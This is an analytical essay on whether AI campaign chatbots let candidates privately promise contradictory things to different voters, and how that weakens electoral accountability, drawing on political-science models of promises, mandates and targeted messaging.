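# AI-Personalized Campaign Messages and Accountability for Election Promises

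## What counts as a promise, a tailored message and a contradiction

An election promise is a candidate's statement that she will, or will not, do something specific if she wins office. Promises help voters choose between candidates and later judge the winner. Both uses work best when everyone knows what the candidate promised. Posters, newspapers and television mostly made promises public, because they carried one message to a whole town or country. Campaigns now send different messages to different people. With a language model (a program that writes text in answer to text), a campaign can hold a separate, private conversation with each voter by text message, phone or chat. A candidate could use those conversations to promise incompatible things to different voters. Whether she would avoid being held to account depends on several things, starting with what counts as a promise.

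### Promises

Political scientists need a strict definition of a pledge to check whether parties keep their word. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, count a statement as a pledge if it commits a party to one specific action or outcome and researchers can later establish clearly whether it occurred. "We support" can show commitment as well as "we will", as long as the support is unequivocal. Whether a statement can be tested usually decides whether it counts. For example, "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is worded as a commitment, but it isn't a pledge because no evidence could settle whether the party kept it.

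Even trained readers disagree about what counts as a promise. When nine researchers independently marked the promises in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto, pairs of them agreed on 74% of the statements on average. When seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, agreement averaged 93%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a share of only the statements that at least one of the nine had marked. Still, identifying promises seems to have been harder than judging whether they were kept.

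Ordinary voters use a looser test. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) reports three conjoint experiments, which are surveys that vary several features of a statement to see which ones sway respondents. The roughly 6,000 participants in the United States, Britain and Denmark counted a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, regardless of who made it or whether anyone could check it. So a voter can be sure a candidate made a promise that no fact-checker would list. The strict sense is the useful one for spotting contradictions, because two statements can conflict only if each rules something out. This report uses "commitment" and "promise" in that strict sense from here on.

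### Four ways to tailor a message

A tailored message is one with content chosen to suit the person or group that receives it. A candidate can tailor a message without data, for example by talking to dairy farmers about milk prices. Microtargeting is tailoring that uses data about individuals to decide who receives which political message. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2018) describes the online form as collecting information about people and using it to show them targeted political advertisements.

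Tailoring covers practices that affect listeners in very different ways. Suppose a candidate named Carol Hadley is running for mayor of a city where about half the households rent.

| Kind of tailoring | Hadley to renters | Hadley to landlords | Can she keep her word to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "I will cap rents, so you can stop dreading the next letter." | "I will cap rents, at a fixed rate you can plan around." | Yes |
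| Choice of issue | "I will run buses all night." | "I will repair the streets downtown." | Yes |
| Selective disclosure | "I will cap rents." | "I will speed up building permits." (She leaves out the cap.) | Yes |
| Contradictory commitments | "I will cap rents." | "I will not cap rents." | No |

Changing the tone leaves both groups with the same facts. Choosing the issue can help voters. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old uninterested in politics who sees an ad about university funding and then reads more about the party. People have limited attention, and a topic that matters only to a few will rarely get airtime in a national campaign. In Britain's 2019 election, First Draft's *UK Election* found that the Welsh party Plaid Cymru reached older voters with messages on free social care and policing, while its ads for younger users generally covered other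 topics. But each voter may see a different one-issue party, and none of them learns how much weight the party gives to the issue they care about.

Selective disclosure means telling each audience only the true facts it will like. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a politician with data on two voters, Alice and Bob. Alice seems to dislike immigrants, so her ads announce a plan to curtail immigration. Bob seems more progressive, so his ads promise to fight discrimination against immigrants in the job market and leave out the plan to curtail immigration. The politician also tells jobless people that monthly welfare payments will rise, and tells people who mainly want lower taxes that nobody will receive welfare for longer than a year. The politician could do all four things in office, and so has told everyone something different "without technically lying".

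Two commitments contradict each other in the strict sense only if the candidate can keep at most one of them. Selective disclosure can mislead just as badly. A landlord who hears only about building permits, votes for Hadley and then gets a rent cap is no better off than if she had told him there would be no cap. He may even be worse off, because if she had promised renters a cap and him no cap, she might have broken her promise to the renters instead.

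A contradiction is easier to prove than selective disclosure. Two screenshots are enough to show a contradiction, even before election day, because Hadley cannot keep both promises whatever she does in office. To prove selective disclosure, an accuser needs everything Hadley told the landlords, to show that she never mentioned the cap. Even then, she can answer that the cap was in her published programme all along.

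Some cases look like contradictions but are not. If Hadley promises a cap in March and publicly drops it in June, she has replaced one commitment with another, and voters can judge the change for themselves. If she tells renters she will cap rents and tells landlords she will treat them fairly, the two statements don't conflict, because the second is too vague to test, even though some landlords will hear it as a promise of no cap. A dog whistle is a single public statement that one part of the audience understands differently from the rest. Everybody receives the same words, so the campaign has no second message to hide. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, quoted in Saunders's *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process* (2020), gives the example of American politicians who call for a crackdown on "inner city" crime and count on some listeners to hear "black".

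### From a promise to a vote

Courts do not normally enforce campaign promises, so if anyone holds Hadley to hers, it is the voters. That requires four steps, in order: she makes the promise; people other than its recipients see it; someone compares it with her other statements, and later with what she does in office; and voters reward her or remove her.

Each link can fail while the others hold. If Hadley tells renters only that she is on their side, she has made no commitment, even if she says it in a public speech. If she promises the cap in private text messages, she has made a commitment, but only the recipients know about it. If she published both promises on her website, one on a page for tenants and the other on a page for property owners, anyone could see them, but the contradiction would have no consequences until a rival, a reporter or a voter compared the two.

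Even if a newspaper does that, her supporters may vote for her anyway. Respondents in *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* were unwilling to hold their own party accountable for a statement even when they considered it a promise. A public database of political ads would repair the second link in Hadley's city, but not the fourth.

### Segmented campaigning before language models

Candidates spoke differently to different crowds long before they had data on individual voters, and their opponents tried to catch them at it. In 1858 Stephen Douglas and Abraham Lincoln debated across Illinois for a seat in the US Senate. At their first debate, in the north of the state, Douglas read out a list of questions about slavery. He wanted Lincoln's answers on record so that he could "put the same questions to him" in the far south, where opinion was very different, and compare the answers. "My principles are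 the same everywhere," he added. House Divided, a history archive at Dickinson College, reproduces the speech. Some newspapers printed the debates in full, so their readers could compare the answers too.

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward argue that mixed messages deprive a winner of the policy mandate, the claim that voters endorsed a specific policy. In a passage that Saunders quotes, they write that in the days of local newspapers, candidates on whistle-stop train tours could tell audiences different things with no fear that anyone would notice. Harry Truman's 1948 tour, the best known of these, fits that description only in part. William Batt, who ran the Democrats' research division, explained the method to Hess (1966) in *William L. Batt, Jr. Oral History Interview*. Truman often spoke in twelve towns a day from the back of his train. Each short speech combined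 local colour, which the staff took from government guidebooks, with a national issue that mattered in that town and the two parties' positions as shown by their votes in Congress. Truman tailored the tone and the issue to each town, but the voting record was the same everywhere. Newspapermen also travelled on the train, so they could have noticed if he had made a promise in Arkansas and reversed it in Indiana.

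Direct mail let campaigns choose their audience by household rather than by town, but voters still received a paper copy. They can save leaflets, compare them and hold politicians to what they wrote, as the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group, points out in *Why it's time to shine a light on 'dark ads' online*. Facebook ads left voters no paper copy. The Society's *21st Century Electoral Laws* defines a "dark ad" as a paid post that only the targeted people can see, that never appears on the buyer's own page and that disappears after viewing. Dominic Cummings, who directed the Vote Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, boasted that the campaign put about 98% of its marketing money into digital advertising without a single press report on how it spent that money.

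The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The "dark ads" election* (2017) counted at least 68 types of tailored ad from the three main parties in one month of the 2017 general election campaign. Such counts measure variety and are weak evidence of contradiction. According to First Draft, the Liberal Democrats launched ten times as many ads as Labour in the first week of the 2019 campaign, but many of the Liberal Democrat ads were nearly identical. The Nation's *Web Puts Dog-Whistle Politics on a Leash*, written while George W. Bush was president, had argued that the web worked against targeted messaging because online scrutiny exposed coded messages to everyone.

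A dark ad is a fixed text that someone at the campaign approved for a group of people. A campaign chatbot (a language model that texts, calls or chats with voters on a candidate's behalf) writes its messages during the conversation, so every voter can get a different version. A landlord can ask it whether Hadley will cap rents and get an answer that no one on her staff has read. Before Australia's 2025 election, the media scholars Daniel Angus and Mark Andrejevic warned in The New Daily's *'Dark ads' challenge truth and our democracy* (2025) of personalised ads "increasingly powered by artificial intelligence" that escape public scrutiny. By the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns were using AI to text voters.

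### The worry and the first reply

Ann Ravel, a former chair of the US Federal Election Commission, told the Guardian in 2018 that a robust democracy needs "people to hear all these ideas and make decisions and discuss", and that "with microtargeting, that is not happening". Her 2019 essay, *A New Kind of Voter Suppression*, is more concerned with the people whom campaigns skip. Poorer and minority voters turn out less often, so campaigns spend nothing on them, and many never receive a political message. Contradictory promises are barely part of her argument. The Guardian's reporter, Julia Carrie Wong, raised that possibility, writing that any candidate on Facebook could promise one thing to one group while showing another group the opposite. Her sentence describes what the tools allowed, which is weaker evidence than a case of a candidate doing it.

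Martin Moore, who studies political communication at King's College London, told the Guardian in 2017 that if a campaign does not engage people openly, nobody can challenge it, and "it's not possible to hold politicians to their promises". King (2022) explains in *Microtargeted Political Ads* that such challenges are difficult because campaigns keep their targeting secret, so rivals and journalists have little chance to rebut messages they never see.

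Moore's "not possible" is somewhat too strong. A renter who received Hadley's promise in private still knows what she told him and will notice if a year passes with no cap. But people who never got the message can't challenge the promise before the vote or judge later whether she kept it. Saunders goes further and imagines a democracy in which parties correspond privately with each citizen and citizens still vote well informed. He concludes that public discussion, though very important, is not strictly necessary to democracy. But he has to assume that the parties never deceive anyone and that regulators monitor the correspondence.

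The first objection is that tailoring is not new. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan called for a ban on targeted political ads, arguing that candidates could not lie so easily if everyone saw the same ones. Reason (2019) replied that politicians aimed messages at particular constituencies long before Facebook. The Bristol Cable (2017) complained that dark ads let a party "wear a thousand faces", but conceded that they somewhat resemble doorstep canvassing. Saunders largely agrees and thinks the change may be one of degree, driven by how much campaigns now know about each voter.

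The reply is right about the history, but the long record of tailoring that Batt described covers tone and choice of issue. It does not show that candidates used to get away with promising opposite things. Earlier tailoring also involved more people who could expose a contradiction. Neighbours stood together at the railway station, and even private canvassing depended on volunteers. For renters and landlords to hear opposite answers on their doorsteps, Hadley would have to instruct dozens of volunteers to give them, and any volunteer could tell a reporter. A chatbot could do the same with a few lines of written instructions that only a handful of staff need to see.

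## How elections hold politicians to their promises

A mayor who has promised renters a rent cap and landlords no cap will have to break one of those promises. Whether this hurts her at the next election depends on how voters decide. They may reward or punish her record, pick the better person for the next term, or check whether she kept her word. Scholars have built a theory of accountability around each of these, and contradictory promises made in private do different harm under each theory.

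Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, defines a politician as accountable to voters if both sides understand that she must act on the voters' behalf, and if the voters can reward or sanction her for what she does. An employee is accountable to an employer in the same sense. The definition does not specify what she must answer for, and her promises are only one possibility.

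### Voting on the record

Promises play almost no part in the oldest of these theories. In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) assumed that all voters have the same income and tastes, and so agree on how much the government should spend. The officeholder wants to spend more because he can overpay contractors and get some of the money back as campaign contributions, lecture fees or business for his law firm. Voters cannot stop him directly, but they can set a spending limit and re-elect him only if he stays under it. He then weighs what he could pocket now against what he would earn by staying in office. If the limit is too strict, he takes the money and accepts defeat, so voters have to set it just loose enough that he prefers re-election.

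In Barro's model, elections therefore control politicians only partly. A higher salary strengthens that control because politicians have more to lose if voted out, while longer terms weaken it because the loss is further away. Politicians in their last term have no reelection to lose, though Barro suggests that parties might keep them in line with the prospect of later appointments. In a footnote, he concedes that his conclusion would change if campaign promises mattered, for instance if courts could enforce them like contracts.

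Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, explained why he left promises out of his model. All politicians in the model have the same abilities and want the same things, so everyone knows what they will do in office and nobody would believe a promise to do anything else. Voters judge incumbents on their record, asking "But what have you done for me lately?", a question Ferejohn credits to a Kansas farmer.

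Voters cannot see how hard the incumbent works, only how well off they are at the end of the term, which Ferejohn models as the incumbent's effort multiplied by luck. They re-elect the incumbent if that result reaches a threshold they have chosen. The incumbent sees what luck has brought, and then either works just hard enough to reach the threshold or does not work at all. If the threshold is low, he can meet it with little effort, but if it is high, he gives up whenever conditions are poor. In the simplest version, where every level of luck between zero and one is equally likely, the threshold Ferejohn calculated gets the incumbent re-elected half the time.

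*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Gieczewski and Li, 2023), a comment with the same title as Ferejohn's paper, corrects an error in that calculation. Voters do better if they demand a lot at first and less later, because the incumbent works harder to reach the easier terms. In the same simple version, the chance of re-election then starts at one half and rises towards about 68%. The correction changes how strict voters should be, but they can still discipline an incumbent while ignoring what he says.

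Voters pay attention to promises. In *Making Policies Matter*, Cruz, Keefer and colleagues found that voters in the Philippines whom researchers told about past promises rewarded incumbents who had kept them. If everyone voted only on how they had fared under the incumbent, private promises would do no harm. A landlord would ignore whatever the chatbot told him and ask four years later whether he was better off.

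### Picking the right person

In Barro's and Ferejohn's models, voters lose nothing by removing an incumbent, because the replacement is identical. Fearon's subtitle contrasts this sanctioning of poor performance with the selection of "good types", politicians who are more honest or more able than others, or who want what the voters want. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) state the case for selection, which is that voters who look ahead will choose the candidate they expect to serve them better, so they will not punish a bad term if the challenger looks worse. On this view, the incumbent's record matters as evidence about her next term.

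Aruoba and colleagues add that voters can punish and select in the same act when politicians differ in whether the temptations of office affect them. A bad term then marks the incumbent as one of those affected, so voters who remove her both punish her and choose better.

Private messages can weaken selection by giving voters false evidence about what a candidate wants. Suppose Hadley has always wanted a rent cap but tells landlords that she opposes one. They will think she shares their view. They will learn otherwise when she brings in the cap, but she will have had a term in office before they can vote her out. This kind of deception is harder for a candidate with a long public record, because landlords can look up how she voted on the council. Voters know little about a newcomer except what she tells them.

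### Keeping one's word

Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls the traditional view "promissory" representation, in which candidates say what they will do and voters later judge them by it. She also describes three newer forms. In anticipatory representation, politicians try to please the voters they will face at the next election. In gyroscopic representation, they follow their own principles, and voters choose them for those principles. In surrogate representation, they speak for people elsewhere who cannot vote for them. None of the three meets the accountability criteria that theorists developed for promissory representation, and Mansbridge derives separate criteria for each.

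So a broken promise is not always a failure of representation. If renters turn against the cap in Hadley's second year, an anticipatory mayor will drop it, and the renters may approve.

Even the promissory view leaves open why a politician would keep a promise once she has the votes. *Political Reputations and Campaign Promises* (Aragonès, Palfrey and Postlewaite 2006) models this with candidates who care about policy and get nothing out of holding office as such. If there were only one election, the winner would do whatever she liked. Every promise would be cheap talk, a statement that a candidate can make without penalty and that nobody can verify when she makes it. Candidates would say whatever won votes, whether or not they meant it, so voters would learn nothing from their promises.

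When elections are repeated, voters can believe a candidate's promises as long as she has never broken one. After a single breach, they never believe her again and assume that she will follow her own preferences. Aragonès and colleagues chose this punishment because voters lose nothing by carrying it out. A threat to vote out any promise-breaker, whatever the circumstances, is less convincing because her opponent at the next election may be worse. Disbelief still hurts the politician, because she can now win only when her own views are closer to the middle than her rival's.

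The more a candidate cares about the future, the further she can credibly promise to depart from her own views. Aragonès and colleagues place policies on a line from −1 to 1, with the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, at 0. The two candidates' favourite policies fall at random points on either side of that voter. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a candidate puts on the next election relative to this one, and it is low if she is impatient or unlikely to run again. When δ is 0.5 or less, voters believe only that she will do what she already wanted to do. At 0.6 they believe a promise up to 0.38 away from her own position, and from 0.75 upwards they believe any promise that brings her towards the middle. Aragonès and colleagues cite Bob Dole as an example of a candidate whose promise was too far from his known views. He met with scepticism when he offered tax cuts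 after years of arguing against them.

This account and the record-based one can lead to different conclusions about which institutions work best. Ferejohn concluded that voters have more control when many parties compete, because a party that loses office is unlikely to regain it soon. Aragonès and colleagues concluded that contests between two candidates make more promises credible, because each candidate is more likely to win again and so benefits more from a good reputation.

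Promises play a fairly modest role in Aragonès and colleagues' model. Candidates could carry out exactly the same policies without announcing anything, if voters somehow all expected those policies and punished any departure. A public promise gives voters a test that everybody knows. The researchers find it hard to imagine how voters could otherwise "magically come to a common agreement" about what counts as acceptable performance.

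### A condition for keeping a promise

A small calculation, simpler than any of the models above, illustrates where secrecy matters. Suppose Hadley has won and now wants to break a promise.

- G is what she gains, once, by breaking it.
- V is what a good reputation is worth to her in each later term.
- δ is her discount factor, so the next term counts for δ, the one after for δ², and so on.
- q is the probability that voters notice the breach and punish it by never trusting her again.

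If voters do punish her, she loses δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). Since they do so only with probability q, her expected loss is q times that amount. She keeps the promise if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

**G ≤ qδV/(1 − δ)**

If G = 1.5, V = 2 and δ = 0.6, the politician's reputation is worth 0.6 × 2/0.4 = 3. She keeps the promise if 3q is at least 1.5, so q must be at least 0.5. If the chance that voters would catch and punish her is only 0.4, her expected loss is 1.2, which is less than 1.5, so she breaks the promise.

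The scrutiny needed to stop a politician from breaking a promise for the same gain depends heavily on δ. With δ at 0.8, her reputation is worth 8, and a chance of being caught (q) of about 0.19 is enough to deter her. With δ at 0.4, it is worth only 1.33, so she breaks the promise even if she is certain to be caught. In her last term δ is zero, which is the problem Barro identified. Secrecy therefore matters most for politicians in between, who have enough of a future to care about exposure but not so much that a slight risk of it deters them.

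Aragonès and colleagues assume that everyone sees everything, so their candidates face the same condition with q equal to 1. They find that fewer promises are credible when voters forgive a broken promise after a few elections. A lower q also makes fewer promises credible.

One number hides two different events, however. Somebody has to notice the breach, and voters have to mind.

Hadley cannot keep two contradictory promises, so she has to decide before the election whether to make both. G becomes the value of the extra votes the second promise brings in, and the right-hand side stays the same. The less likely she is to be caught, the smaller the gain needed to tempt her.

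### What privacy takes away

If Hadley privately promised a landlord "no cap" and then breaks her word, he will know, but he can withdraw only his own support. Suppose a tenth of her reputation's value depends on the landlords who received that promise. Even if they all notice, she loses 0.3 instead of 3, far less than the 1.5 she gains by breaking it. She would risk more in a close race, where a tenth of her supporters could decide the result, or if a landlord gave the messages to a newspaper and everyone else believed they were genuine.

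The larger loss of accountability comes before the vote, because renters and landlords can't compare Hadley's two promises. If they could do so in October, she would lose votes before she held any power, so this check works even on a politician who never intends to run again. Nothing voters learn after the election can check such a politician, because she already has the office she wanted.

When campaign promises are private, voters also lose the common test that Aragonès and colleagues describe for judging a politician after the vote. A candidate might promise renters a rent cap, promise landlords there will be none, and talk to downtown shopkeepers only about street repairs. If the city has a rent cap four years later, renters will say she kept her word and landlords will say she broke it. The shopkeepers, who have new pavements, will have no complaints. Each group is right about the promises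 it received, but none can say how reliable she is in general. Her next opponent can't campaign on her broken promises either, because he doesn't know what she promised.

### Many voters, many standards

Fearon points out that accountability is harder in elections because a politician answers to many people at once, rather than to one boss or a group that acts as one. Ferejohn models how bad this can get in the second half of his article, where the incumbent produces something of value and also decides how to divide it among voters. Each voter cares only about her own share and votes to re-elect him if it is large enough.

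In a hypothetical city with three neighbourhoods of equal size, each announces that it will support the mayor if he spends at least $10 million on its roads. He needs only two of them, so he pays two and leaves out the third. The third would be better off asking for $9 million and taking the place of one of the others, which would then have a reason to ask for $8 million. Demands are stable only at zero, where the mayor does no work for anyone and is, in Ferejohn's words, "entirely uncontrolled by the electorate". Challengers cannot help the voters, because a challenger who offered the neighbourhoods more would have no reason to pay once he had won.

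In Ferejohn's model, voters can regain control of the mayor by judging him on the total amount of road repair in the city instead of their own share. If all three neighbourhoods do this, he gains nothing by dividing the repairs cleverly, and they have as much control as a single voter would. Gieczewski and Li's correction changes how much control that is, but it is still more than the zero control they have when each neighbourhood judges him by its own share.

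Ferejohn's example of a divided city applies only partly to private promises. Its neighbourhoods undercut one another because they know what the others are asking. A landlord who doesn't know what Hadley offered the renters cannot underbid them, so private promises would not push demands down in the same way. But private conversations do encourage voters to hold a politician to separate standards. If a chatbot has told a voter what Hadley will do for her street, her natural question four years later is whether Hadley did it. A politician who faces separate standards has to satisfy only the majority that is easiest to please.

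Voters may resist this better than they do in the model. Ferejohn cites research in which many voters seemed to judge governments by how the whole economy had done rather than by their own finances. Voters can apply an overall standard like this without reading other people's messages, because growth, crime figures and potholes are visible to everyone. But Ferejohn also expected voters to disagree about which overall standard to use, and candidates to tempt groups away from it with favours. Messages tailored to individual voters are well suited to offering such favours.

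Not every voter has to keep track of an incumbent's record. Ashworth and Fowler (2020), in *Electorates versus Voters*, compare a single rational voter with a crowd of voters who have documented limitations, and ask when the crowd can still produce good results. In a close election, an incumbent has reason to fear even a small group who judge her on her whole record. But judging performance is a poor substitute for checking promises about values or about who should pay for what. Voters can learn from a citywide total that the mayor has worked hard on the roads, but not whether there should have been a rent cap.

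### What a winner may claim

Politicians also use promises after the election as a source of authority. A mayor who campaigned on a rent cap, for example, might tell a reluctant council that the city voted for it. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward distinguish this kind of policy mandate from the right to rule. A candidate who wins under the rules gets the right to rule, but she gets a policy mandate only if people voted for her on the understanding that she would carry out that policy.

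Suppose Hadley is elected mayor with 54% of the vote. Her supporters are renters who had heard that she would cap rents (30% of all voters) and property owners who had heard that she would not (24%). Nobody else has a better claim to the office, but she cannot tell the council that the city has endorsed either position, because neither group is a majority of voters.

Saul (2016), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language*, is more pessimistic than Goodin and Saward about how covert messages affect democracy, and she takes a stronger position on mandates. She argues that if a candidate wins office by misleading single-issue voters about their issue, the candidate's right to rule is in doubt too. In the example, whether this applies depends on the margin. If Hadley had won by 51% to 49%, and two points of her support came from owners who would have switched to her rival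 had they known about the cap, their switching would have made her lose by the same margin.

The arithmetic is sound, but it would be very hard to use because ballots are secret and people's later accounts of what would have changed their minds are unreliable. By the same reasoning, any winner whose public lie decided the election would also lose office, and few people would want losing candidates to be able to argue this after every election. The arithmetic is more useful for measuring how serious the wrong can be than for deciding who should govern.

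### Dog whistles and private promises

Goodin, Saward and Saul were writing about dog whistles, messages that everybody hears but only some people understand. A dog whistle can carry something close to a policy promise. Saul's example is George W. Bush, who made a point of opposing Dred Scott, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that slaves remained their owners' property even in free territory. This baffled most listeners, who assumed that any politician opposes slavery. But opponents of abortion often mention Dred Scott alongside Roe v. Wade, the decision that protected abortion rights, so to them Bush was signalling that he wanted Roe overturned.

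Critics can decode a remark like that because they have heard it too. Saul cites the political scientist Tali Mendelberg's research on the 1988 presidential election as evidence that such decoding matters. An independent group that supported George H. W. Bush ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a black prisoner who had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave from prison. It showed his photograph and never mentioned race. Among voters with high racial resentment, those who saw more of the advertisement were more likely to favour Bush. That link began to weaken after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. Other campaign events might explain the change, so this alone would be weak evidence, but Mendelberg's experiments supported the same conclusion. Racial resentment predicted people's policy preferences after an implicitly racial advertisement but not after an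 openly racial one.

Jackson could make his accusation because the advertisement was on television. If Hadley gives landlords a private assurance, outsiders have no message to examine, and in that respect a private contradiction is worse than a dog whistle. It is also cruder, because two screenshots with opposite promises are much harder to explain away than a coded phrase like "Dred Scott", which a politician can always insist she meant literally.

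Tillyris (2023), in *Dog-whistling and democracy*, argues that double meanings are not always bad for democracy, and separates the technique from the racist content that usually comes with it. In January 2009 Barack Obama spoke of "American dreams that are being deferred", which black listeners recognised as an allusion to the poet Langston Hughes. Such an allusion can express solidarity with people whom politics has long excluded. Tillyris argues that democratic politicians often need such signals because they work in a messy setting, and that some dog whistles are a "lesser vice" than zealous candour.

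One of Tillyris's cases, taken from the journalist Peter Oborne, comes close to tailoring. In 1999 Tony Blair gave Guardian journalists an interview with an anti-monarchy book on display, as if he had been reading it. When he spoke to the Daily Mail, which has many monarchist readers, he denied any sympathy with republicanism. Oborne thought Blair had a gift for persuading opposite groups that he was on their side.

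But having a book on his desk didn't commit Blair to anything, and anyone could buy both newspapers. Tolerating ambiguity is therefore easier to defend than tolerating contradictory commitments. A politician who is vague with everyone keeps a coalition together by leaving a question open, while one who promises the cap to some voters and no cap to others has given two incompatible answers. Tillyris himself accepts that incompatible commitments cast doubt on a speaker's truthfulness.

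### Whether there was ever a mandate to lose

A more radical objection is that elections do not give winners a mandate for their policies, even when every message is public and honest. Voters choose between packages of policies, and a package can win even if a majority opposes each policy in it. Suppose Hadley campaigns openly for a rent cap, night buses and street repairs, and her rival opposes all three. The city's voters form five equal blocs, and each votes for the candidate it agrees with on more issues.

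| Bloc (20% of voters each) | Rent cap | Night buses | Street repairs | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Against | For | For | Hadley |
| B | For | Against | For | Hadley |
| C | For | For | Against | Hadley |
| D | Against | Against | Against | Rival |
| E | Against | Against | Against | Rival |
| **Total in favour** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** | **Hadley, 60%** |

Suppose Hadley wins by 20 points even though 60% of voters oppose each of her policies. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real electorates rarely divide this neatly, but the example shows that support for a policy can't be inferred from an election result.

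Ferejohn thought the evidence that people vote on issues was fairly weak. Voters tend to reward a government that has brought growth and avoided major wars, however attractive the opposition's policies are. If so, a government's re-election is mainly evidence that things were going well.

This weakens the complaint that private promises destroy policy mandates, since those mandates may have been weak to begin with, but the complaint still has some force. Bloc A dislikes the rent cap, but knew that it came with the buses and the street repairs and accepted the bargain. Hadley can fairly tell those voters that she is doing what she said she would do. She could not say that to the property owners whose votes she won by privately ruling out a cap. Mandates are also not the only reason to hold politicians to their promises. Even a voter who thinks that mandates are a fiction has reason to want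 to know whether a candidate keeps promises.

### A democracy by private correspondence

Saunders tests whether democracy needs public campaigning by imagining "Democracy 2.0", where equally funded parties with thoughtful policies campaign through private correspondence. One objection is that citizens there would be too passive. Saunders replies that parties could answer citizens one to one, just as a teacher can teach ethics online without group discussion. Another is that citizens would lose touch with how other people live, and he replies that the material they receive can include other people's perspectives. He concedes more to the objection that citizens ought to engage with one another and reach a shared understanding. He says that a democracy without this may fall short of the ideal but is still a democracy.

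When Saunders published this in 2020, the one-to-one correspondence was unrealistic because no party had enough staff to write to every voter individually. Language models have removed that obstacle, but his other conditions are no closer to being met. Parties have unequal funds and some deceive people, and he regards public discussion as a safeguard against both problems. He also warns that more discussion alone may not help, because people who have all received the same targeted advertisement may discuss it at length and only confirm one another's prejudices.

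Accountability survives in Democracy 2.0 because of two stipulations. The first is that the parties are honest, so their letters to different citizens cannot contain incompatible promises, and after the election everyone can judge the winner by the same programme even though nobody announced it in public. The second is that regulators monitor the letters. An official compares the promises, as voters, rivals and reporters do in a public campaign, and citizens have to take the official's word for the result.

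## When private messages win votes that public ones would lose

Saunders's democracy by private correspondence depends on honest parties and on an official who reads all the letters. Without the official, honesty alone does not protect voters. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) models a challenger who never says anything false but uses private messages to win elections that he could not win with public ones. Other economists, starting from different assumptions, have reached very different conclusions, including that private messages can leave voters better informed.

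### An honest challenger with two audiences

Suppose Hadley is challenging a sitting mayor, and the only issue is how strictly the city limits rents. Each policy is a point on a line from −1 (very strict limits) to 1 (no limits), with the current rules at 0. Hadley knows which policy, x, the city would have if she won. Voters know only that x is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. Renters like −0.2 best, slightly stricter than the current rules, and landlords like 0.4 best. Hadley needs votes from both groups to win. The numbers come from Titova's main example, which is not about rents.

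If x replaces the current rules, a voter whose favourite policy is v gains 2vx − x², which is the squared distance from v to the current rules minus the squared distance from v to x. Renters therefore gain only from policies between −0.4 and 0, and landlords only from policies between 0 and 0.8, so no policy makes both groups better off.

Hadley cannot win a public campaign. Voters who have all heard the same message share the same expectation of x and the same uncertainty about it. A group supports her only if 2v times the average x is at least as large as the average x², and the average x² is always positive if she might change anything. Renters have a negative v, so they must expect a negative x to support her, while landlords must expect a positive one, so no shared expectation can satisfy both groups.

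Titova lets the challenger name any range of policies that contains his true policy, and he can name different ranges to different people. So Hadley tells renters whether x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells landlords whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8.

| Voters and what they know | Average x | Average x² | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters who hear "between −0.4 and 0.2" | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
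| Landlords who hear "between −0.4 and 0.8" | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Landlords who hear both messages | −0.1 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Either group, if it hears nothing | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

By assumption, voters who expect to break even vote for the challenger, so Hadley has made each range as wide as she can without losing the voters who receive it. Both groups support her when x is between −0.4 and 0.2. That interval covers 0.6 units of a 2-unit line, so her chance of winning has risen from 0% to 30%.

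Landlords accept their message because it leaves open the policies they would like most, from 0.2 to 0.8. But when x is in that range, Hadley has to tell renters that it is outside theirs, and she loses, so she never gets to enact those policies. If landlords also saw the renters' message, they would know that x is at most 0.2 and would expect to lose 0.12, so they would vote against her. Renters would learn nothing from the landlords' message, because its range is wider than the one in their own.

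Hadley's two messages are both true and do not contradict each other, so a fact-checker who compared them would find no lie or broken promise. Her vagueness is close to selective disclosure, and it wins her the election because each group lacks information that the other has.

### The case for publishing every message

Titova concludes that publishing all campaign ads would be the most effective remedy. Voters might still know too little about the challenger, but they would all have the same information, which in her model is enough for them to choose correctly as a group. Publication would work even if nobody punished Hadley for her private messages, because landlords would learn what renters had heard.

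However, landlords would have to read the message sent to renters before the vote, or hear about it from someone who had. Titova notes that 1,433 of Vote Leave's targeted ads became public only after the 2016 referendum, when Facebook gave them to a parliamentary committee. Even an archive available before the vote would not help landlords if nobody consulted it.

Titova finds that private messages help the challenger more when voters are further apart. If the landlords' favourite policy moves from 0.4 to 0.5, Hadley's chance of winning rises to about 34%, because the landlords dislike the current rules more and will accept a bigger risk to replace them. But private messages cannot win over people who like the current rules best, since any change makes them worse off. If Hadley cannot get a majority without some of those people, she loses whatever she tells the others.

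Titova's 30% is an upper limit. The same model allows outcomes in which voters treat any vague message as bad news, so the challenger has to reveal everything and loses. Reaching the limit also requires that only the challenger advertises privately. If both candidates can do so equally well, voters end up choosing as if they knew everything, so a candidate needs better data or technology than the opponent to win this way.

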